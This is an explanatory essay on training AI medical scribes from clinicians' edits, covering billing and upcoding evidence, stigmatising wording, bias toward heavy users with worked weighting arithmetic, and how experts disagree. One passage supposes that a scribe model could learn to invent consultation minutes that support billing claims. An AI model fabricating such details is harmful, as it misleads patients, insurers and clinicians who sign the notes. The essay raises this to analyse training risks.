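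The best evidence on whether scribes raise bills comes from a University of California, San Francisco study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026). It compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't, before and after adoption, across 1.2 million visits. Billing was measured in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price medical services. Adoption was associated with 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Part of the weekly increase came from about 0.8 extra visits a week. Insurers didn't deny a larger share of claims. But Holmgren and colleagues couldn't tell whether the extra billing reflected more services, more accurate codes or upcoding, which means billing for a more complex visit than took place.

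Figures from vendors are larger. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026), from the Peterson Health Technology Institute, cites a case study of the scribe Suki in which one health system earned an extra $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the San Francisco figure. Suki distributes that case study as evidence of its product's return on investment. Dai and colleagues cite a report from Abridge that diagnoses used to adjust Medicare Advantage payments rose by 14% per visit at a Virginia health system.

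Insurers argue that bills are rising faster than care. LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents a large group of insurers, put the cost of AI-backed billing tools at about $942 million over two years, without a matching increase in treatment. HFMA (2026), the association of healthcare finance managers, covered an earlier estimate of $2.3 billion over about three years from the insurers' data partner. Blue Cross Blue Shield's *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* attributes about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member, or less than two percentage points, to more intensive coding. These estimates are weak evidence about scribes in particular. The news outlet Digital Health Insights noted that one of the association's analyses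 did not identify which AI tools, if any, the hospitals had used.

The American Hospital Association calls the accusations unsubstantiated. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes higher codes to older and sicker patients, the movement of simpler cases out of hospitals, changes in coding rules and more accurate documentation. It also lists evidence that insurers themselves upcode, though this has no bearing on what hospitals do. Sicker patients could explain much of the national trend but can't easily explain the San Francisco result, since Holmgren and colleagues compared physicians in the same health system over the same weeks and adjusted for patients' other illnesses. According to Axios, the insurers and care providers in the Peterson institute's working group agreed that coding had become more intensive, especially in 2025.

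Scribes probably raise billing somewhat. Dai and colleagues argue that the higher codes often reflect details that busy clinicians used to leave out, such as a longstanding illness. This is plausible, and the steady denial rate in San Francisco fits it. But the rate may also have stayed steady because insurers didn't notice upcoding. PHTI adds that even accurate coding would raise the cost of healthcare.

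All these studies measure the effect of the whole product, so nobody can say how much of that effect comes from training on clinicians' edits. Vendors also deliberately build in billing support. Dai and colleagues note that Ambience advertised its scribe in 2025 as a leading system for documentation and coding. Clinicians' edits can add to that support, and a model can't distinguish a doctor who records a neglected illness from one who inflates a bill, because both add a diagnosis to the note.

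Ungrounded billing edits are the most dangerous. If clinicians often add "35 minutes, mostly spent on counselling" from their own knowledge of the visit, the model may learn to invent the minutes, just as it might invent a potassium level. The invented number would then support a claim for payment.

Insurers' reactions can also end up in the training data. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began to lower many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported them. Clinicians who respond by adding more justification to their notes are teaching the model an insurer's audit rule, because training treats those edits like any other improvement.

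### How edits change the patient's words

Patients in the United States can read their clinical notes online for free, but one of the Irvine clinicians described notes as "mainly for clinicians". Another wanted to change "black stool" in a draft to "patient denies melena", using the medical word for black stool caused by bleeding in the gut. This clinician acknowledged that they would never say "melena" to a patient.

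In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections by 241 Irvine clinicians. They used a dictionary of everyday terms and their clinical equivalents to find where one had replaced the other. A replacement counted only if the everyday term disappeared from a section and its clinical equivalent newly appeared there, as when "high blood pressure" became "hypertension". They found 7,576 replacements in 5.8% of the sections.

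They put this at 1.2% of the everyday terms that clinicians deleted, though their totals for each section imply closer to 0.7%. By either figure, clinicians rarely replaced an everyday term with a clinical one. They mostly cut terms of both kinds, with everyday terms falling by 28.1% between draft and final note and clinical terms by 29.1%. The dictionary is also crude, since two of the most frequent replacements were "therapy" to "treatment" and "medication" to "drug", neither of which makes a note much more technical.

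Shorter notes may be easier for patients to read, or they may leave out what patients care about. Cho and colleagues did not test how well patients understood either version. They found that clinicians varied widely in how much they cut, but that three broad groups of specialties did not differ significantly. Much of the cutting may therefore be personal habit rather than a specialty's norm, although such broad groups could easily hide differences between, say, neurology and cardiology.

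Other edits change how the patient comes across. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of draft and final sections from Irvine for 251 terms that earlier research had identified as judgmental or blaming. At least one appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed 4,014 instances of these terms and added 7,253.

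The percentages overstate how common stigma is, because the list includes many words with innocent uses. The most frequent was "control", which must often refer to blood pressure or blood sugar, and "failure" presumably often came from "heart failure". But the same list was used for drafts and final notes, so some of the changes are hard to explain by innocent uses alone. "Apparently" appeared at most 38 times in the drafts but 1,148 times in the final versions, although a few clinicians who use the word often could account for much of this. "States" rose from 360 to 1,674. Clinicians also added "poor historian", a traditional phrase for a patient who gives a muddled account, 11 times.

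Words like "states" can make a patient's symptoms sound doubtful, though many doctors consider the wording neutral. *Beyond Words* (2026), a paper on teaching medical students about ethical documentation, compares a patient "with 10/10 pain", which treats the pain as a fact, to one "stating he has 10/10 pain". The distinction is sometimes useful, because another doctor needs to know what the clinician observed and what the patient reported. But if a model learned to write "states" before every symptom, its notes would cast doubt on patients whose doctors believed them.

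Such wording can affect care. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* (2026) cites evidence that the term "substance abuser" worsens clinicians' attitudes and makes appropriate treatment less likely, compared with "substance use disorder". *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* (2025) found that Black patients had higher odds of stigmatising language in their records when they gave birth. If clinicians add doubtful wording more often for some groups, a model might learn that pattern, since the transcript can contain clues to which group a patient belongs to.

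Counting words won't always show which version treats the patient better. In one edit from the content analysis, a clinician rewrote a passage that included a patient's view of her symptoms, "which she believes are related to her thyroid condition", and recorded verifiable information instead. "Believes" is on Zhou and colleagues' list, so deleting it counts as an improvement. But the patient might reasonably object that her record no longer includes her own explanation.

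### How far to defer to the profession

One argument for deferring to clinicians and training on whatever they write is that experts have tacit knowledge, which they can't easily put into words. A psychiatry clinician in the Irvine interviews described "reading between the lines" to infer what patients mean. Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond human ears*, point out that a scribe works only from sound and misses body language and visible distress. Customs can also preserve this kind of knowledge. Clinicians often add "pertinent negatives", relevant symptoms that the patient does not have. These tell the next doctor which diagnoses someone has already considered, though they can look like padding to an outsider. A developer who stripped out hedges because they seemed defensive might remove one that would have prompted a repeat test.

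Another argument is accountability, since the clinician signs the note and may have to defend it in court. Dai and colleagues want physicians to retain authorship of their notes and review diagnoses and billing details themselves, with automatic acceptance switched off. A vendor that overrode clinicians' wording would be making medical judgments while leaving clinicians with most of the liability.

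But customary practice can be wrong even when clinicians widely agree on it. Doctors can agree on "poor historian" because they all learned it from other doctors. Patients, meanwhile, can't edit the drafts. Someone who finds "apparently" in her record can complain to the clinic, but her complaint doesn't become a correction to the draft. The employers and workers who pay for higher bills through their premiums can't correct it either. Topaz and colleagues add that patients may not expect anyone to train AI on their conversations.

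Tacit knowledge and accountability are also better reasons to defer to a doctor about her own note than about a shared model. What she noticed in one patient's face doesn't apply to the next patient, and training on edits based on it teaches the model to guess. She is accountable for the note she signs, but if the model learns a hedge from her and adds it to another doctor's draft a year later, that doctor is accountable instead and may not notice that the wording reflects someone else's habit.

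A reasonable rule would be to train on a norm only if clinicians would be willing to explain it to the patient. Clinicians would readily tell a patient that they can't rule out lupus yet, but most wouldn't tell her that they wrote "apparently" because they weren't sure they believed her. The rule is harder to apply to billing, because a patient may welcome a sentence that gets her operation approved and resent one that raises her share of the bill. For billing, the most important thing is that the sentence is true, and a hospital's billing auditors are better placed to check that than a model developer.

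Applying such a rule requires knowing why a clinician made an edit. A developer could add "needed for billing" and "safer legally" to a one-click list of reasons. The Irvine clinicians were candid about both, but they were speaking to researchers who removed their names from the transcripts. They might be less candid in a log that a lawyer could later request.

A hospital that wants particular legal or billing wording can put it in a template instead of relying on the AI to learn it from clinicians' edits, and it can also show the template to patients and insurers.

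## Correcting for the weight of heavy users

If every edit counts equally in training, the clinicians who make the most edits influence the model most. The number of edits a clinician makes depends first on how often they use the tool, which varies greatly.

The largest published count comes from the Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente's patients in Northern California. Between October 2023 and December 2024, 7,260 of its physicians used an AI scribe in about 2.5 million visits. According to Permanente Medicine's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*, which summarises the group's analysis in NEJM Catalyst, the top third of users accounted for 89% of activations. On average, physicians in that third therefore used the scribe about 16 times as often as the others. According to Kaiser Permanente's *AI assists in medical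 visit note-taking*, nearly 3,500 physicians used it in at least 100 visits. Slightly more than half used it in fewer, though some of them presumably started late.

These figures count uses, and edits could be more or less concentrated. There is also some reason to think heavy users write differently. The Permanente physicians most likely to adopt the scribe had already been spending more time on notes per appointment and seeing fewer patients a day. People who wrote long notes before they had a scribe may well want the scribe to write long notes too.

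### How a profession shrinks to a training set

Selection bias is error that arises when the people or cases in the data differ systematically from those left out. In clinicians' edits, it begins with which hospitals use AI. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers from 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 73% used AI to document visits in 2025. Hospitals in larger systems were 16 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use generative AI. Hospitals with Epic, the market-leading electronic record, were 20 points more likely to use it than those with other vendors' records, and hospitals in the most deprived areas were 5.5 points less likely than others.

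Many clinicians who have access to a scribe don't try it. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville switched one on for more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day in January 2025. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) report in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* that 1,223 had tried it by the end of March. Some of the others didn't know about it, had no time to set it up, were happy with the way they already worked, or didn't want AI writing their notes. Others had an Android phone, which the app didn't support.

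Scribe adoption varies widely between places and is rising. NEJM Clinician describes a study of about 8,600 outpatient clinicians in which 20% adopted a scribe, while Medical Economics (2026) reports that 70% of physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, now use one in their daily practice. Where nearly everyone uses a scribe, non-users matter less, but a few people may still make most of the edits.

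Adopters also leave the scribe off for many of their visits. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 emergency departments of Inova, a health system in Virginia. Of 329 clinicians, 166 used the scribe, for a total of 8.6% of the network's notes. The median user used it for 16.2% of their own notes, and the middle half of users each produced between 55 and 663 AI-assisted notes. Kashiouris and colleagues suspect that clinicians skip the scribe when a conversation is multilingual or often interrupted, or when the patient can't talk, but they couldn't test this. If they are right, edits from such visits will be scarce even among heavy users, so giving some clinicians more weight than others won't fix the shortage.

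Some people stop using the tool. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) surveyed 598 general practitioners for *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*. Of these, 40% were using a scribe and 23% had given one up. Among the 136 who had stopped, 32% cited a lack of support from their practice, 28% cited medicolegal and liability issues, and only 10% said they saw too little benefit. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has reason both to hedge and to abandon the scribe, so the most cautious doctors may be missing from the data.

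At Vanderbilt, clinicians stopped or cut back more because of the drafts, which they found wordy or wrong, disliked for their style, or spent longer editing than writing would have taken. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation of a pilot in England, likewise found that some primary care staff stopped early because of inaccuracies and templates that were hard to change. These people have the most to correct, and their corrections stop when they leave. Leaving isn't common everywhere, though. When Kashiouris and colleagues followed up about a year after the launch, they counted 202 active users among 414 clinicians and only 20 dropouts.

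Clinicians who stay edit at very different rates. Cho and colleagues sorted 207 of the Irvine clinicians by how much they changed. The 28 most intensive editors cut a net average of 133 everyday terms, compared with about 17 for the 175 moderate editors, and four clinicians changed nothing. A heavy user who also edits intensively can dominate the data even more than the usage figures suggest. The analysis excluded 34 clinicians for contributing ten or fewer note sections, which is a sensible way to avoid noise but also removes the lightest users.

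Finally, the developer may not be able to use all the edits. In the Davis pilot, 31 volunteers produced 7,545 notes, between 10 and 809 each, but because of technical problems the vendor could supply note-level editing data for only 960. Taylor and colleagues report that 935 of those came from family practice and internal medicine, and none from dermatology, endocrinology or obstetrics and gynecology. Contracts exclude some hospitals' data entirely, and patients can refuse to be recorded. Of the 141 scribe users in the survey by Blease and colleagues, 63% routinely asked for consent, and most of those said no more than a tenth of patients declined.

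### Research on users has the same bias

Studies of these tools often reach the same enthusiastic people. Guo and colleagues drew 27 of the 30 clinicians (90%) in their Irvine interviews about editing from a pool of heavy users with more than 50 AI-assisted visits. That pool included only about half of the active users (87 of 163). They say they did not intend the sample to represent everyone.

Surveys can be even more lopsided. At Inova, 15 of 329 clinicians answered the workload survey after the launch, and all 15 were active users. Their average workload score was 40 points lower, on a 100-point scale, than that of the 25 people who answered before the launch. Wright and colleagues surveyed only people who had tried the scribe. Of these, 22% replied, and most of those who replied said they would be disappointed to lose it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports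 that an earlier Kaiser Permanente study analysed only clinicians with at least 100 AI-assisted notes.

The problem predates AI scribes. When Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed ChatGPT users about feedback in May 2023, 72% of respondents used it at least weekly, 63% were men, and more than three quarters were under 35. At the time, about 15% of American adults had ever tried ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to click a thumbs up or down.

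### A worked example

Suppose 100 clinicians use an AI scribe. Ten heavy users make 200 edits each and 90 light users make 10 each. The heavy users are a tenth of the clinicians but supply 2,000 of the 2,900 edits, or 69%.

Suppose also that 80% of the heavy users' edits add hedging, compared with 20% of the light users'. Both shares are unrealistically high, since changes of certainty were rare in the Irvine content analysis, but they make the arithmetic easier. If the developer pools all the edits, 1,780 of the 2,900 add hedging, or 61%. If the developer weights each clinician equally, the share is 26%.

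Both percentages are correct, because the first describes the average edit and the second the average clinician. A developer who looked only at the pooled edits would conclude that clinicians usually add a hedge, although 90 of the 100 rarely do. The filter that Jeong and colleagues tested keeps edits that "most clinicians would make". How often an edit appears in the pool is poor evidence of that, and the number of different clinicians who make it is much better evidence.

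### Caps and equal weights

The simplest remedy is to cap how many edits the developer keeps from each clinician. With a cap of 50, the heavy users supply 500 edits and the light users still supply 900, so 41% of the remaining edits add hedging. With a cap of 10, that share falls to 26%, but the developer discards 1,900 edits. A cap also limits the damage one malicious user can do.

If the developer caps the number of edits from each clinician, it should choose which edits to keep at random. Keeping each clinician's first 50 would over-represent what people do while they are still learning the tool. No cap is obviously correct, and in this example the choice between 10 and 50 changes the result by 15 percentage points.

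Equal weighting keeps all the edits but makes some count for more. Each clinician gets a total weight of 1, divided evenly among their edits. If a heavy user made 200 edits and a light user made 10, each edit has a weight of 1/200 for the heavy user and 1/10 for the light user, so one edit from the light user counts as much as 20 from the heavy user. In fine-tuning, the developer can multiply each example's effect on the model by its weight.

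The cost is that the result depends mostly on the 900 edits from light users. Statisticians express this cost as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted edits that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The weights add up to 100, one for each clinician, and 100 squared is 10,000. The squared weights add up to 2,000 × (1/200)² + 900 × (1/10)² = 0.05 + 9 = 9.05. Dividing 10,000 by 9.05 gives about 1,105, so the 2,900 edits are worth about 1,105 equally weighted ones. This is slightly better than the 1,000 edits left by a cap of 10, because the heavy users' extra edits show their own habits more precisely.

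But the formula treats every edit as independent evidence, and edits by the same person tend to be alike. If a doctor hedges everything, 200 of her edits reveal little more about the profession than 10 would. In the extreme case where each clinician always does the same thing, only the number of clinicians matters. If we then replace the weight of each edit with each clinician's total weight, the same formula gives the number of equally weighted clinicians the data are equivalent to. For the pooled data, this is 2,900² ÷ (10 × 200² + 90 × 10²), or about 21.

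| Method | Edits kept | Heavy users' share of the weight | Share that adds hedging | Effective number of edits | Effective number of clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool everything | 2,900 | 69% | 61% | 2,900 | 21 |
| Cap of 50 per clinician | 1,400 | 36% | 41% | 1,400 | 58 |
| Cap of 10 per clinician | 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 1,000 | 100 |
| Equal weight per clinician | 2,900 | 10% | 26% | 1,105 | 100 |

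Real clinicians are somewhere between perfectly consistent and completely unpredictable. For a habit such as hedging, the last column is probably more accurate, and in that column the developer gains precision by weighting clinicians equally.

Weighting users equally works badly when some have made very few edits. If the 90 light users had made only one edit each, the effective number of edits would fall to about 111, and one careless edit by a light user would count as much as all 200 edits by a heavy user. The developer can require a minimum number of edits or limit the largest weights, but both bring back some of the original bias toward heavy users.

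Counting every doctor equally also doesn't balance specialties. If 60 family doctors and two rheumatologists contribute edits, family medicine gets 97% of the weight. Giving each specialty a fixed share would help only if each had enough edits. Guo and colleagues made sure to include small specialties in their content analysis, but this often meant two notes per specialty, which is too few to learn the norms of a field like infectious disease medicine.

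### Weighting towards the whole profession

Caps and equal weights balance only the people already in the data. Inverse-probability weighting is meant to make the data represent a larger group, such as all the clinicians in a health system. The developer uses known traits, such as specialty and working hours, to estimate how likely each clinician was to contribute edits, then weights each contributor by 1 divided by that probability.

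In a hypothetical health system with 300 family doctors and 100 surgeons, 180 of the family doctors and 20 of the surgeons contribute edits. Their probabilities of contributing are 60% and 20%, so each contributing family doctor gets a weight of about 1.67 and each contributing surgeon a weight of 5. The 180 family doctors then represent all 300, and the 20 surgeons represent all 100. The surgeons' share of the total weight rises from 10% to 25%, which matches their share of the staff. By the same formula as before, the 200 contributors are worth 160 equally weighted ones. The developer then divides each clinician's weight among their edits, so that heavy users don't regain their advantage.

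Survey researchers routinely use this method. Richwine and colleagues used it because only some of the hospitals they surveyed responded. They estimated each hospital's chance of responding from traits such as size, ownership and region, and gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that rarely responded.

The method fails if people select themselves for reasons that the developer hasn't recorded. The British surveys show how large the remaining error might be. Men made up 58% of Derksen and colleagues' sample but only 41% of general practitioners in England, and the sample was younger. Weighting the answers raised the share of current scribe users only from 40% to 43%. Yet Blease and colleagues found that 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners they surveyed in August 2025 were users. Timing may explain part of the gap. But if doctors who like scribes are more willing to answer questions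 about them, adjusting for age or sex won't remove the effect.

### People who never use the tool

No weighting method can recover the habits of a group that contributes nothing. If no urologist in a health system ever uses the scribe, their estimated probability of contributing is zero, and the weight, 1 divided by that probability, is undefined. If a few urologists do use it, their edits can represent the rest only on the assumption that the others would have made similar ones.

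How safe that assumption is depends on why people stay away. It seems reasonable for the Vanderbilt clinicians with Android phones, since a doctor's choice of phone probably has little to do with how firmly she states a diagnosis. It is much less reasonable for those who distrust AI or think their notes are already good, because their views about notes are why they are missing.

The possible error is large. Suppose the 100 clinicians in the worked example have 100 colleagues who never use the scribe, roughly the proportion at Vanderbilt and Inova. If none of the colleagues' edits would have added hedging, the average for all 200 clinicians is 13%, and if all of them would have, it is 63%. We therefore can't tell from the weighted figure of 26% whether hedging is a minority or majority habit.

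Only evidence from the non-users can narrow that range. A developer could pay a random sample of them to edit drafts from recorded visits. Even 30 people could reveal a large difference, although they would be working as annotators, without a real patient in front of them. The non-users' existing notes would also be useful for comparison, but risky as training material.

### The case for listening to heavy users

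Heavy users may deserve some of their extra influence because they know the tool and its faults best. Suppose an AI scribe confuses two similar drug names in one draft out of 200. Someone who reviews 800 drafts will see the error about four times, while someone who reviews 10 has about a 5% chance of seeing it. Downweighting the heavy user's corrections would hide a fault that only heavy users are likely to find.

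Adopters aren't necessarily less expert than their colleagues either. In Derksen and colleagues' survey, the odds of having used a scribe were about three times as high for doctors who train other general practitioners as for those who don't. More experienced doctors were also more likely to have used one, but that link disappeared after adjustment for other traits.

A developer could also argue that the model should suit the people who use it. If the heavy users in the worked example receive most of the drafts, a model that hedges the way they do will save the most editing time overall. On this view, 61% is the right target, and a target of 26% would give too much influence to people who barely use the product.

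How much people use the tool today depends partly on how well its drafts already suit them. A model that learns heavy users' habits gives everyone else more to change, and slow editing was one reason people at Vanderbilt gave up. The next round of data would then contain even fewer edits from lighter users, and the pooled figure would move further towards the heavy users.

Experienced users may also learn to work around faults instead of correcting them. Some of the Irvine clinicians found that the scribe might keep an early version of a patient's story unless they restated the correction aloud. Clinicians who always do this no longer need to fix the draft, so the fault disappears from their edits but still affects new users.

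The case for giving heavy users' edits full weight is strongest when they correct facts. If the transcript shows that the patient takes 5 milligrams and the draft says 50, the developer should keep the correction at full weight, however many edits the person who made it has contributed. But using a scribe every day doesn't give a doctor more authority over how firmly her profession should state a diagnosis. For hedging, length and tone, equal weight per clinician is a better starting point, adjusted for specialty where there are enough contributors. To weight edits differently, the developer first has to separate changes in hedging from factual corrections.

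A hospital that wants to know how much the weight of heavy users matters can ask the vendor how many clinicians contributed training data, what share of the edits came from the most active tenth, and how frequent the main kinds of edit are, both with all edits pooled and with each clinician weighted equally. If the two sets of frequencies are close, the heavy users probably make much the same changes as the other contributors.

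## What to do when experts disagree

Weighting clinicians equally settles how much each one counts, but not what the model should learn when two careful clinicians make opposite corrections. Suppose one adds "cardiac cause not excluded" to a draft about chest pain, and another deletes the same words from a nearly identical draft. A model trained on both edits learns to include the caveat about half the time, without learning when it should.

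The developer may not notice that clinicians disagree, because normally only one clinician edits each draft. To measure disagreement and find its causes, the developer has to give the same drafts to several experts.

Some disagreements won't matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), experts gave matching answers to 65.2% of 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. Adjudicators examined the mismatches and found that the two answers were interchangeable in 39.2% of them and that the difference was clinically insignificant in another 36.4%. Only 8.4% were clinically significant disagreements.

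### Four sources of disagreement

When a disagreement does matter, one of the experts may simply have slipped, such as by misreading a dose. Slips look random in the data. An expert who has slipped will often give a different answer to the same item a few weeks later, and will usually concede the point once a colleague explains it.

Experts may also lack information and fill the gap with different guesses. If so, they should agree more once they receive the missing record.

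Experts sometimes disagree because they work in different settings, and each is right about their own work. A lawyer in another state might keep a non-compete clause that a California lawyer would strike out, because California generally doesn't enforce such clauses. These disagreements occur between specialties, jurisdictions or clients' businesses rather than within them.

Experts who differ on principle still disagree when they have the same facts and work in the same setting. They stand by their answers when they review them, and the reasons they give predict how they will judge other cases.

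To tell these apart, a developer needs to show experts some items twice, add information to other items, record each expert's setting and ask for reasons. The text of the edits alone is rarely enough, and the tagger described earlier did little better than chance at recognising personal edits.

### Lawyers who judged the same documents

The longest-running argument about slips comes from litigation, where lawyers must find every document relevant to the other side's request. *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) used a review that 225 lawyers did for a US Justice Department investigation of Verizon's purchase of the telephone company MCI. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers re-reviewed 5,000 of the documents. Team A agreed with the original decisions on 75.6% of documents and Team B on 72.0%. The two teams agreed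 with each other on 70.3%.

Even these percentages overstate how much the reviewers agreed, because most documents were irrelevant and reviewers could often agree by chance. Both new teams called 580 documents relevant, which is only 28% of the 2,067 that at least one team called relevant.

A senior Verizon litigator who co-wrote the study settled the 1,487 documents on which the teams split. He sided with Team A 796 times and Team B 691 times, so neither team was clearly better. In a larger exercise, seven teams coded the same 28,000 documents and all agreed on only 43%, according to Barnett and Godjevac, two consultants on legal document review.

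Roitblat and colleagues attribute some of this disagreement to tiredness and distraction, which is plausible because the review ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, for about four months. They also point out that lawyers define relevance more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent, the risk and the stage of the case. On this view, many disagreements come from differences in setting or strategy, and there is no single set of correct answers.

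Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreement is error. They first show that inconsistency doesn't prove a question is subjective. They asked 11 volunteers, most of them well-known lawyers or judges in the field, to say without a ruler which of 25 letter Ts were taller than wide. The volunteers gave nine different answers, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled the question.

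Grossman and Cormack then turned to a public experiment in which law students and contract lawyers had judged about 49,000 documents against seven mock requests. Participating teams could appeal a decision to a senior lawyer, who had also written the guidelines on what counted as relevant. The teams appealed about 5% of all the assessments and won 89% of the appeals. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the reversed decisions and judged that the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, while about 5% were arguable. They had expected most of the decisions to be debatable.

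This is good evidence that reviewers make many plain mistakes, but one person had already decided what relevance meant in this setting. The sample may also favour clear errors, since teams would most want to appeal those and would be most likely to win. Grossman and Cormack had both helped run the experiment, and Grossman had been one of the senior lawyers. When she blindly reconsidered ten documents on which Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable, she confirmed her original decision on only five.

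The two accounts are compatible. Once a senior lawyer has set the standard for relevance in a lawsuit, most remaining disagreements are probably mistakes, but the standard changes from one lawsuit to another. A developer can therefore correct mistakes within a case fairly confidently, but shouldn't treat one case's definition of relevance as a correction of another's.

### Physicians who marked the same answers

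In medicine, the largest body of overlapping judgments comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers. Physicians decided whether a model's response met a written criterion, such as advising emergency care when needed. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75% in OpenAI's own analysis. They reanalysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians and found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

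Physicians agreed on 77.5% of cases, leaving 22.5% in dispute. But they marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians ticking boxes at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing information was the clearest cause of disagreement. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question left out context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2% where it contained no such uncertainty. They split on only 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because they agree that a good answer to an unsettled question should admit that it is unsettled. Many of the difficult judgments in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with two separate groups of physicians, also involved gaps. The answers were plausible but left emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans implicit.

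But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of the rest is unexplained. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in marks. Slips could explain much of the remainder, but no physician marked the same case twice, so we can't tell how much from the data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who reread a borderline slide agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

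*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, relies on adjudication, with three or more physicians writing and revising each scoring rubric over three phases. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the company's finding that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access. A doctor can lose points on such a test either by making a mistake or by reasonably disagreeing with the physicians who settled the rubric.

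### Three psychiatrists with three outlooks

The most detailed evidence of disagreement over principle comes from *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction, and collected 360 replies from four language models. Three certified psychiatrists trained together for 90 minutes, then separately rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model had written it.

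Inter-rater reliability was measured by intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the responses. Researchers commonly call anything below 0.40 poor. The correlation over all eight qualities was 0.269, so about 73% of the variation came from differences between the psychiatrists and from error. For individual qualities, it ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly a response explained the AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening.

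The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the most dangerous situations. The six most disputed responses all concerned suicide or self-harm. Ratings of responses about suicidal thoughts differed from the psychiatrists' mean by an average of 0.598 points, compared with 0.461 for responses about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). That difference is statistically significant but only about 0.14 points. Responses that risked reinforcing hallucinations were marginally more disputed than those about suicidal thoughts, at 0.602.

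In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent way of judging. Expert A first asked, "could this hurt someone?", and was lenient towards responses that were safe but limited. Expert B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Expert C emphasised users' cultures and circumstances. Since an AI can't know these, C wanted it to say that it was an AI and not a professional.

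The ratings for boundaries fit this description closely. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues conclude that further discussion couldn't resolve the disagreement, because one psychiatrist would have to abandon a clinical philosophy.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the rubric seems to have caused part of the split. A 2 meant the response had no disclaimer and overstepped into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 meant it clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care when needed. A response that recommended a doctor but had no disclaimer matched half of each description. If the rubric had separate items for disclaimers and referrals, A and C might have agreed on nearly all the facts. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is necessary, but a developer can ask them that directly.

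A reliability score can also be low because the ratings vary little. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians gave identical scores 83% to 87% of the time, yet their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.00 to 0.18 because almost all the scores were high. C's long run of 2s would have a similar effect.

Jafari and colleagues also interpret the harm ratings in a way that contradicts their own rubric. A 5 means no foreseeable harm, but they read C's high scores as a sign that C saw the most harm. If C followed the printed rubric, C saw the least harm of the three psychiatrists, and the paper's account of C's outlook needs revision.

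The study is small, as its authors acknowledge. Three psychiatrists trained in the United States can show that principled disagreement exists, but not how common it is. The users were invented, and each psychiatrist saw only one reply instead of a whole conversation, so some disagreement may reflect different guesses about the user. No psychiatrist rated the same response twice, so slips can't be separated from stable views. People can also construct a tidy philosophy after the fact when an interviewer asks for one.

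Other experts have agreed much better on similar material. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three communication experts rated 200 supportive text conversations on 21 questions. Their median agreement was 0.55, compared with 0.147 overall for the psychiatrists on the same measure. They agreed most about visible behaviour, such as whether someone gave practical advice, and less about whether a reply communicated understanding. Breaking a vague quality into observable parts can therefore remove a lot of disagreement before anyone has to decide whose principles should prevail.

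Some disagreement among experts will remain. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 25 physicians 50 dilemmas with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or letting the patient go home. In 24 of the 50, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Chance-corrected agreement was only 0.244, though the researchers had deliberately selected hard cases.

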